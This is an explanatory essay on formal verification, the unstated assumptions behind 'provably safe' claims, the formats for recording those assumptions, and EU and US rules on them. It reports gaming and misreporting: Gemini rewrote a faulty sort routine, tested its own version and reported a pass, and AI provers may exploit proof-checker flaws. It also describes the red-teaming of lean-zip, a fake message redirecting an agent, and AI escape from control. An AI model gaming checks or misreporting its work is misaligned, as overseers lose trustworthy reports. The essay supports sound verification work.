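Such a proof shows which model answered, but not whether the model is safe. If engineers had a safety proof for a model, they could tie it to the fingerprint, which would give Dickson's remote user something to check. For physical machines, the advocates propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. The buyer would still depend on someone having inspected the machine before the sensors were installed.

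### Explicit assumptions or false assurance

Hatfield-Dodds's most general criticism is that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

The defenders, including Ammann as well as Dalrymple and colleagues, reply that every approach has the same problem but theirs at least makes it visible. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes a proof's limits as "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful".

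Suppose one supplier has run a water tank for a thousand days without an overflow, and another has a proof that its tank won't overflow if the sensor and valve work and no other water gets in. Relying on the first supplier's record means assuming the same conditions, and also that the next thousand days will be like the last, but no document lists those assumptions. The proof lists its conditions, so an engineer who has it knows to check the sensor.

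Critics worry about people who hear the phrase "provably safe" without the list of assumptions behind the proof. In January 2026, two formal-methods practitioners warned against a "false sense of security" in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum. They adapted an old joke about statistics to "lies, damned lies, and proofs".

Both sides make predictions about people that researchers could test. If the defenders are right, reviewers who receive a proof and its assumptions should find a planted fault, such as a sensor that reads low, more often than reviewers who receive test results. If the critics are right, buyers who hear "provably safe" should skip more inspections than buyers who hear the qualified claim. Both predictions could come true, because the reviewers would read the proof itself, while the buyers would only hear a description of the system.

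Failures of verified systems provide another test of whether proofs make their assumptions explicit. After each failure, investigators could check whether the assumption that failed was on the published list. If it was, somebody neglected a stated condition, and if it wasn't, the proof did not make its assumptions explicit. The evidence so far supports the defenders less than their argument suggests. The seL4 developers publish a thorough list, but Li and colleagues found that authors often leave conditions unstated, and Manheim's online post about self-driving cars gained most of its conditions only after Habryka objected.

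### What cheap proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but to help with modelling and specification only when it was too late. AI has improved at finding proofs faster than he expected, but so far he has been mostly right that modelling and specification are harder.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with ordinary AI subscriptions built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. The author is a formal-methods specialist and does not claim that others could do the same. Smith, reporting on Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, described formal verification as previously "too expensive for almost everyone".

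In November 2026 Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* presented formal verification as a remedy for "slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. The January essay had already argued that proofs can be slop too. An AI may define a concept wrongly and so make the theorem trivial, assume that a program always finishes when that was in doubt, or prove something about a simpler program. The essay's writers once asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting routine in which they had planted a fault. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

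An AI under pressure to produce a proof may also exploit the proof checker. ACL2, a long-established proof tool, has a setting that lets users add code that it trusts without checking. The essay shows ACL2 accepting that 1 + 1 = 3 when this setting is used. The developers of Agda, another proof language, keep a list of bugs that allow a false statement to be proved. When the essay appeared, 9 were open and 74 closed. These flaws matter more when the proof comes from a program that has learned to get results by any available means. Lean's documentation now describes a way of checking proofs that is meant to withstand such programs.

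Longer theorems don't remove the difficulty. Engineers can add the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor to a specification, but somebody then has to review it, and it may be as hard to understand as the original program. In 2025 Mike Dodds, who works on formal methods at the company Galois, published an article titled *Specifications Don't Exist*.

### A bug beneath a verified program

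In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a researcher had Claude attack it over a weekend. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

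One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It keeps the sum in 64 bits, so if a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round from 2⁶⁴ + 23 to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file triggered the bug, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026. A fix was already on its way when the researcher published the account.

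The other bug was in the code that reads a ZIP file's headers, a part that no proof covered. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, ran out of memory and crashed.

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original. A program that returned its data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip made itself, so a developer who read nothing else would not learn how the program handles a file made by an attacker. The project proved other properties too, and the verified code withstood the attack, so the gaps in this theorem didn't lead to a bug here.

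The test proposed above gives a mixed result for lean-zip. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every Lean program, so an expert would have known to suspect it. Anyone who searched the code for theorems could have seen that the proofs about headers were missing. A user who had heard only that lean-zip was verified would not have known to look in either place. The researcher's title errs in the opposite direction by suggesting that the bug was in the part Lean had proved correct.

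### From safe AI to safer infrastructure

A programmer who supports verified software raised another problem in the discussion of Dickson's essay. Engineers can prove that a program does what they want and resists attack, but proving that it is no threat to anything else is much harder, because the proof would have to cover everything the program might damage. For example, a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world, and no specification contains the code of every such server.

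Omohundro's approach avoids part of this problem by verifying the server. He said he wanted to protect infrastructure, including software, cryptography, hardware and even social institutions, from attacks by AI. Engineers have good models of the first three and decades of practice with them. For him, "provably safe" describes a future goal, and he expected most of the necessary changes to come only after large AI-powered attacks.

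Others make a narrower case for formal methods without calling AI "provably safe". *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that advanced AI could justify securing a power grid well beyond the level that would otherwise be worthwhile, since this might make it harder for a model that had escaped human control to take over. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

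ARIA now funds this kind of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build verified software for running language models. One danger it addresses is that customers whose requests share a graphics chip might see each other's data. A theorem that rules this out would protect people from an ordinary and serious failure, even if the model gave terrible advice. ARIA promised in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is true when an AI searches for proofs, because a checker can confirm them. But if an AI also drafts the specification, somebody has to read it and decide whether it describes the protection customers need.

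## How engineers record the assumptions behind a proof

People can review a proof's assumptions only if someone has written them down. Engineers already do this in several formats, from a web page about one piece of software to an international certification scheme. These formats can be compared by whether they name the assumptions, whether someone can check that each one holds, and whether the record changes when the system does. It also matters whether the assumptions stay attached to the short label, such as "verified" or a certificate's grade, because most people see only the label.

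### seL4's public list

The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish its assumptions on one web page for readers who know about computers but not about formal verification. Amazon's engineers likewise list the assumptions behind their verified cryptographic library in its documentation.

The entry on virtual memory covers the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data, which can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this assumption by proving a set of conditions about the kernel. The proof checker can't check whether the set is complete, so the developers write that "you have to trust us" on that point.

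Another entry concerns the proof that secrets do not leak between programs, which assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information could escape. "We know this not to be the case", the developers write. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores data but not timing, so a program might still learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes.

The list of assumptions has been a good guide to where defects occur. According to seL4's page on its proofs, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' own account, but it covers more than a decade of use.

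Each assumption on the list also creates work for someone. The developers review the unproved low-level code by hand and run hundreds of tests for every code change, including tests of functions that the proof takes for granted, such as managing the processor's cache. They also shorten the list when they can. On some processors a separate tool now verifies the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler if they build the kernel with the right settings. An older version of the list, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, includes about 600 lines of assembly code, while the current one includes about 340 for ARM processors.

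seL4's proofs apply only to certain configurations, which the developers list on a different page, so a user could satisfy every listed assumption and still have no guarantee. For example, there is no proof for running the kernel on several processor cores at once. A file of caveats in an older copy of seL4's source code warned that only the version for one ARM chip had the full set of proofs.

seL4's developers are less careful on the home page than in the list. The home page promises proofs of properties up to the "absence of information leakage". A few lines below, it sums up the assumptions as assembly code, boot code, machine interface, hardware and DMA (devices that write directly to memory). The summary leaves out timing, the gap that most limits the promise about leakage. The abstract of their research article, *seL4*, states its assumptions immediately after the claim: "We assume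 correctness of compiler, assembly code, hardware, and boot code."

### Lean's axiom printout

Engineers who list a proof's assumptions by hand can forget some. The proof checker Lean can automatically list one kind of assumption, the axioms. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, defines them as statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a user types "#print axioms" and the name of a theorem, Lean displays every axiom the theorem relies on, including those it relies on through other theorems.

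Lean can print the axioms a proof depends on. It has three standard axioms that mathematicians use routinely, one of which lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection. Other axioms are warning signs. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing step, Lean adds an axiom that can prove anything, and the printout lists it. The printout also shows when a proof has Lean run a compiled calculation instead of checking each step, which makes the proof depend on the whole compiler and not just on Lean's small core. One command for doing this creates a separate axiom for each use, so a reader can see exactly which result the proof assumes.

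The status document for libcrux, the encryption library whose build settings skipped some proofs, listed one of the skipped files as fully verified. In Lean, the printout of a theorem's axioms would show that the theorem relied on a step marked "sorry", whatever anyone had written in a status document. Developers can also store the expected printout next to a theorem, so that Lean reports an error if an update to somebody else's library brings in a new axiom.

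The printout doesn't include the theorem's own assumptions. In a 2022 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, Yakov Pechersky gave a valid proof that 3 = 4 on the assumption that 1 = 2. Lean's report was "no axioms". This is correct, because the theorem is "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4", and Lean can prove that without relying on any axioms.

For the water tank, the theorem's statement would include the three assumptions about the sensor, the valve and other water, but the printout would omit them. It would also omit the convenient assumption that water never enters a nearly full tank faster than it leaves.

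A wrong definition can also go unnoticed. Suppose an engineer types one zero too many and defines "overflow" as a level above 1,000 litres. Lean will accept a proof that the 100-litre tank never overflows, and the printout will show no problem. According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Of the four kinds of condition, the printout covers only part of one, the trusted base.

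Software can track a theorem's own assumptions if someone writes them down in a form it can read. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 89 published algorithms that make language models faster or smaller. For each algorithm, an AI model wrote a proof as a graph that links every theorem to the assumptions and definitions it uses. Lean checked the proofs, and a separate test confirmed that each proof document accounted for every line of the algorithm's logic.

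When someone changes an assumption, the links show which theorems need a new proof. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words and a large model checks them together. One later algorithm dropped the assumption that every draft has the same length. Its graph shows that only the claim about cost depended on that assumption, so the proof that the output stays the same still held. Sadalski and colleagues were looking for better algorithms rather than safer systems, but an engineer who changed the valve on the tank would want the same information, which a prose list can't supply.

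### The Common Criteria certificate

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A supplier pays an approved laboratory to evaluate its product, and a government body confirms the result. The product then receives a grade from EAL1 to EAL7, which reflects how thorough the evaluation was. A separate document, the Security Target, describes what the product protects against and in what setting. The Security Target may follow a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product.

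Windows 2000 received grade EAL4 in October 2002. NIAP, the American scheme that confirmed the result, describes the expected setting in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) as "a relatively benign environment". The setting is one where administrators are trustworthy and competent, only authorised people can reach the machines, and every computer on the network is under the same management and follows the same security rules. A machine that exchanges data with the public internet does not meet the last condition.

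In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that a buyer learns nothing useful from the EAL4 grade alone. Someone who needs software that paints the screen black could buy a program with an EAL4 certificate showing that it reliably paints the screen red. Shapiro translated the requirements behind the Windows certificate into advice: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't use email, and don't install software unless you completely trust its developer.

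Shapiro was less fair about the evaluation itself, writing that EAL4 does not require anyone to examine the software. NIAP reports that the laboratory installed Windows in five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each and added tests of its own. Shapiro was also working on a rival research system meant to earn EAL7. But the main criticism is still sound, because it is based on the published requirements. Shapiro acknowledged that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete at the time.

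Jarvis (2004) pointed out in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that a Protection Profile is optional, and complained that people often overstate what a grade means. If a product follows no profile, a buyer has only its Security Target to go on.

Four days after the date on NIAP's report, Microsoft (2002) announced the "highest level" of certification for "the broadest set of real world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. One executive said that certified products could still have vulnerabilities, and the company offered guides to setting up a secure system. Microsoft didn't mention the assumptions about the setting in the announcement or in its *Overview*, a longer paper for customers that explained both the grade and the profile.

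Microsoft's *External Security Measures* tells administrators that secure operation "does not depend on any requirements being met by the environment". The next sentence refers them to another chapter for the assumptions about the environment. Both sentences can be true because the Common Criteria uses "requirement" and "assumption" as separate technical terms, but an administrator who stopped after the first would have been badly misled.

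In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Shapiro (2002) blamed part of the problem on "grade inflation". The people running the scheme worried that buyers would think good security was impossibly difficult, so they described the lower levels a little too generously.

The certificate also went out of date quickly. It covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating* (construx, 2002), a reader's comment on a Linux news site, reported that by 12 December Microsoft had already issued two "critical" security bulletins and one "important" one that month. Administrators had to choose between running the evaluated version with a known flaw and installing a fix that the laboratory had not evaluated. The certificate also covered Microsoft's procedures for correcting flaws, but not the corrected system itself.

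The same thing happened with the next versions of Windows. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) noted that the protection profile behind the new EAL4 certificates mattered more than the grade.

### Minimum assumptions for self-driving cars

IEEE 2846 sets out assumptions for a whole industry instead of one product. Carmakers, suppliers, universities and governments worked on it together, and the engineering association IEEE (2022) published it in April 2022. It describes common driving situations and lists what a developer must assume about other road users in each one.

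A presentation by the working group, IEEE (2022), lists assumptions for different driving situations. When a self-driving car follows another vehicle, its developer has to set a limit on how hard that vehicle might brake. When the car drives alongside another road user, the developer has to set limits on that road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and reaction time. The presentation also lists assumptions for junctions where a building or a bus may be hiding someone.

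The standard names these quantities but leaves developers to choose the values. In the Mobileye example, where both cars travel at 90 km/h, the gap depends heavily on the limit for the car in front:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Gap the formula requires |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 65 m |
| 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| 10 m/s² | 86 m |

Each developer could say it had considered the assumption. The presentation notes that German rules let developers assume at most 10 m/s² for vehicles ahead. It also cites a study of people crossing against the rules, which found an average speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and other sources that put a running pedestrian at up to 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A person takes almost two seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane at 1.8 m/s and less than one second at 4.6 m/s.

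A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives advice on how to pick the values for a particular setting, update them as a situation develops, and test whether they were good choices (IEEE, 2025). For example, a developer might raise the assumed speed of a pedestrian who starts to run. IEEE also approved an amendment to the main standard in 2025.

IEEE 2846 suggests checking methods that range from formal proof to tests on public roads, but it sets no pass mark. The scope given on the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". The warning belongs there, but an advertisement that mentioned compliance with IEEE 2846 could easily leave it out. The working group made a bolder claim in a presentation, calling IEEE 2846 the only standard in its field that provides "a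 framework for acceptable risk".

### Safety cases

A safety case can bring these records together, because it covers the whole system and not just the proof. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has different symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. For the water tank, the main claim might be that it will not overflow. The context would be that the tank stands indoors and holds 100 litres. The evidence would include the proof and the sensor's calibration records, and one assumption would be that nobody connects a hose.

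The separate symbols let an assessor see at once that evidence supports the claim about the sensor but not the assumption about the hose. The assessor can then ask for a lock on the inlet.

Some notations make this distinction less visible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses claims, arguments and evidence as its three basic elements. An argument links a claim to "what we know or are assuming", so an assumption can be part of an argument without having its own symbol.

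Lee and colleagues sort claims about AI systems into three types that can overlap. Roughly, these are claims that something is true of the system, claims that it is safe within stated limits, and claims about what it can and cannot do. They also sort evidence into seven families, one of which is formal methods. In the tank example, a proof would support the claim about the controller's logic, but the claims about the sensor and the building would need other kinds of evidence.

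One proposal includes software for each stage of the work. Developers would use one tool to build a safety case and update it after each round of tests. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use another to check that the safety case is complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry would keep every approved version. The hardest problem is keeping the safety case current, because many companies build products on a language model that another firm runs and can update without notice. A safety case might then describe a model that customers no longer use.

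A safety case can also fail because its writers don't notice an assumption and so don't record it, whatever notation they use. In 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all fourteen people aboard. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years.

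### Who answers for each assumption

Of these formats, only some safety cases record who is responsible if an assumption fails. Ciliberto and colleagues include this in their design for proof-carrying contracts. An AI agent working under such a contract can act only through a program called the Airlock, and must attach to each action a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

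In one example, a family hires a travel company's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. A fake message asks the agent to send the passport to a different address. That address doesn't belong to an approved recipient, so the agent can't prove that it does, and the passport isn't sent. This works even if the agent has been fooled or was dishonest from the start.

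The guarantee rests on seven assumptions. The proof checker accepts only true statements, and the models of the agent's tools cover everything the tools can do. An automatic control routine starts the contract correctly and keeps it within its terms. The Airlock runs exactly the action whose proof it checked, and the agent has no other way to act. The last two, from the first section, are fidelity, meaning that the records keep matching the world, and adequacy, meaning that the terms secure the protection the parties want.

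Before signing, the parties go through the conditions behind these assumptions and choose how to handle each one. Someone may prove it, a named party may take responsibility for it, they may reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or they may knowingly accept the risk. They also record what evidence they have and what will happen if the assumption fails. For the water tank, the record might look like this:

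| Condition | How the parties handle it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The control rule keeps the level at or below 95 litres | Proof | Software developer |
| The valve shuts on command | Assigned responsibility | Valve manufacturer |
| The sensor is accurate | Reduced risk: a second sensor and yearly calibration | Maintenance firm |
| No other water gets in | Accepted risk | Building owner |

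A buyer can learn more from this table than from a plain list, because it separates what someone has proved from what someone has only promised. It also shows whom to ask for new evidence when the manufacturer supplies a new valve. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point about a payment company that changes its access rules, since the record shows which contracts depend on the old rules.

A promise to pay for damage is not evidence that the damage won't happen, as Ciliberto and colleagues stress. The people who accept a risk also may not be the ones it harms. If a building's owner accepts the risk of a flood, the tenant downstairs may suffer the damage. Ciliberto and colleagues raise this problem but leave it to other institutions to solve. Whether ordinary customers could write such contracts, and whether agents could find the proofs in time, is still untested.

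### How the formats compare

| Format | Names the assumptions | Someone can check them | Keeps up with changes | Stays with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's list | Yes, with explanations | Partly, by review and testing | Yes, when the developers revise it | Partly, as a summary without timing |
| Lean's printout | Axioms only | Yes, by running one command | Yes, automatically | No |
| Common Criteria certificate | Yes, in the Security Target | The buyer has to check the setting | No, it covers one exact version | No |
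| IEEE 2846 | Yes, but without values | Partly, since there is no pass mark | Partly, through amendments and new values | No |
| Safety case | Yes, if the writers notice them | Yes, by an assessor | Only if the owner revises it | No |
| Proof-carrying contract | Yes | Depends on how the parties handle each one | Shows what to review | Within the contract only |

Lean's printout does best on checking and updating because it covers so little. A computer can list axioms quickly, since they are part of the logic, but a person has to inspect a tank to find out whether rain can get in. Engineers therefore can't replace the other formats with an automatic one. They could still automate dependency tracking, as Sadalski and colleagues did, and have people review whatever a change affects.

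Labels are a weakness of almost every format for recording assumptions. Even people who write careful records give them bold names. Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, set out seven assumptions in detail under the subtitle "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break".

Shapiro suggested writing the grade for Windows 2000 accurately, as "CAPP/EAL4", with the initials of the Controlled Access Protection Profile in front. Most buyers wouldn't know what CAPP meant, but they could see there was something to look up.

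## What regulators can require and the public can understand

Engineers can keep careful lists of assumptions, but other people usually write the labels that buyers see. Regulators can require companies to write down their assumptions and can penalise misleading claims. By December 2026 the European Union and the United States had rules of both kinds. Legislators wrote them for AI and advertising in general, so applying them to proofs takes some interpretation.

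### Assumptions in European files

Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier must prepare technical documentation before selling a "high-risk" system, such as AI for hiring, policing or running public utilities. *Annex IV* of the Act requires the documentation to cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", foreseeable unintended outcomes, and any relevant changes the supplier makes later.

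Suppose an AI controller keeps the water tank in a town's supply from overflowing. The controller could count as high-risk. If it did, a supplier whose proof assumed a perfect sensor would have to record that assumption, and an official who read the record could ask who tests the sensor.

But the annex is specific only about assumptions concerning the people the system is meant for, so a supplier could write about those and forget the sensor. The file is for the authorities, and buyers and the public may never see it. Suppliers of AI for utilities also assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the product goes on sale. Business customers do get instructions for use, which must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Those should include a sensor that misreads in the cold.

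These duties don't apply yet. A new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems sold on their own (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives the EU more time. The wording about assumptions could therefore change before any supplier has to follow it.

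### When a safety justification stops holding

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may choose another way to show compliance, and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

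A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a report on each model before releasing it, justifying in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles a conditional guarantee in form, although the justification can rest on tests and judgment instead of a proof.

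Suppose a developer considers its model acceptable because a small verified program blocks every action that breaks certain rules. That judgment depends on the condition that the model has no other way to act. If someone found a way around the program, the condition would fail and the developer would have to update the report. Developers must also update it after a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions.

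Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send, without delay, an interim version that includes these conditions. Developers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards in broad terms, but it can leave out the conditions.

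### False statements in California

California's law SB 53 more directly targets what companies tell the public. It became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of frontier models, which are among the largest AI models, from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

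The ban could apply if a developer announced that its containment system made escape "mathematically impossible" without mentioning an assumption that its engineers doubted. It would not have applied to Mobileye, VIPER or libcrux, because none of them is a frontier model.

The ban also exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. People often honestly mistake a conditional proof for an unconditional one, so the exception could protect an executive who repeated "provably safe" without understanding the theorem. A court might still find the statement unreasonable if the company's own engineers had listed the conditions.

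Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require them to include the assumptions behind those assessments. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

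### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, can act against deceptive claims about any product. Under a policy it set out in the early 1980s, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have that support. VIPER's 1988 advertisement promised a proof that nobody had finished, so it would not have met this standard, though VIPER was a British product.

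The FTC's 1983 statement on deception makes advertisers responsible for any false meaning that reasonable consumers could take from an advertisement, even if it could also be read in a way that is true. A car buyer, for example, may take "verified" to mean that the car can't fail. The FTC judges advertising for specialists by how specialists would understand it, so the makers of an encryption library for programmers have a better defence than a carmaker advertising on television. The carmaker can't rely on small print to correct the claim, because the FTC accepts that reasonable people may read only the headline.

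In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had built the underlying model to classify academic writing. The 98% claim might have been defensible for academic writing, but the advertising left out that condition.

### The Pieces settlement

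Texas used its own consumer law in a similar case. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement and described the company's figures as "likely inaccurate".

The law firm Troutman (2024) notes that Pieces denied breaking the law. According to Healthcare Dive, the company stood by its error rate and pointed out that the settlement involved no money. No court tested the error rate, so the case doesn't establish that it was wrong.

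WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, the settlement requires Pieces to state what any advertised measurement of its AI's output means and how it was calculated. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations. Breaking these terms counts as initial evidence of a violation under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, which the company would have to rebut.

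The definition of an error rate affects how often errors should be expected. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, each with 50 statements about a patient. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the hospital should expect one every 100 days. At one per 100,000 statements, it should expect one every two days.

The method used to estimate an error rate matters as much as the rate itself. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours. If a hospital knew that a company had checked only 2,000 outputs, it would know that the company had based its advertised rate on something other than those checks alone.

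Terms like these would also work for proofs. The seller of a "formally verified" tank controller would have to explain that "verified" means engineers proved, for a model of the tank, that the controller meets the specification "the tank never overflows". The seller would also have to disclose the sensor's reasonably knowable limitations. But Pieces can avoid explaining its measurements if an independent auditor's findings support its claims. That alternative would be a mistake for proofs, because an auditor could truthfully confirm that a proof is valid and the buyer would still see the label without the proof's conditions.

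| Rule | Does it ask for assumptions? | Who sees them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes, for design choices | Authorities | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, the conditions that would undo the justification | The AI Office | Optional; enforcement of the underlying rules has begun |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it bans misleading statements on catastrophic risk | Nobody | In force |
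| US advertising law | No, but leaving one out can be deceptive | Buyers, if the seller adds it | In force |
| Pieces settlement | Yes, as limitations | Customers | Binds one company |

### What AI companies write in their safety frameworks

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

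One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", measures that give positive evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it is capable of doing so. Stelling and colleagues list formal verification as an example.

| Company | Score for stating assumptions |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% |
| Meta | 25% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% |
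| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% |

Google DeepMind earned its 50% for acknowledging that such measures need assumptions, for example about how a model is inclined to behave, but it did not set out the assumptions for any particular measure. Meta got credit for noting that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable.

Even in this critical study, the criterion on this subject accounts for less than 1% of a company's total under the published weightings. Amazon came first, with 50%, on a different criterion, which assesses whether companies show that their security measures are good enough. It did so partly because it uses formal methods to verify some of those measures.

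Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they may have missed assumptions that a company states in other documents. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the scores come with the passages and reasoning behind them, so anyone can check whether a company deserved its 10% score.

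The threat of fines may lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases, and some frameworks that had become weaker between versions without an explanation. A law that fines companies for breaking their frameworks also needs to specify what they must promise in them.

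### What people understand by a mathematical guarantee

Advertising law depends on what ordinary people take a claim to mean. Researchers have tested how people understand claims about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that organisations use to collect or publish statistics while revealing little about any one person. Engineers can adjust the strength of the guarantee.

A simple version uses coins. An employer asks staff whether they are looking for another job. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The guarantee limits the ratio of these two probabilities:

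P(reports "yes" | truth is yes) ≤ e^ε × P(reports "yes" | truth is no)

The same limit applies to every other possible report, and also when the two truths are swapped. The ratio here is 3, so ε, which sets the strength of the guarantee, is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy. If 10% of staff are looking for jobs, a "yes" from one person raises the employer's estimate of the chance that this person is looking from 10% to 25%.

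This guarantee has conditions too. If the employer asks the same question three times and someone reports "yes" each time after fresh tosses, the ratio is 27 and the estimate rises to 75%. The guarantee also depends on who adds the randomness. In the coin version, staff do it before anyone sees their answers. In another common version, the organisation collects the true answers and adds randomness only to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker who breaks into its database can read every true answer.

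In 2021 Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles published surveys of 2,424 people on what they expected from differential privacy. They collected descriptions that organisations and journalists were already using, showed people one of them, and asked which leaks they thought the system would prevent. People cared about the leaks that differential privacy protects against, but their expectations varied haphazardly with the description they had read, and some descriptions would mislead people about the system they were using. For example, a description that is accurate when phones add the randomness is falsely reassuring when a company stores the true answers. Calling a tank controller "verified" misleads people in the same way when its sensor is unreliable.

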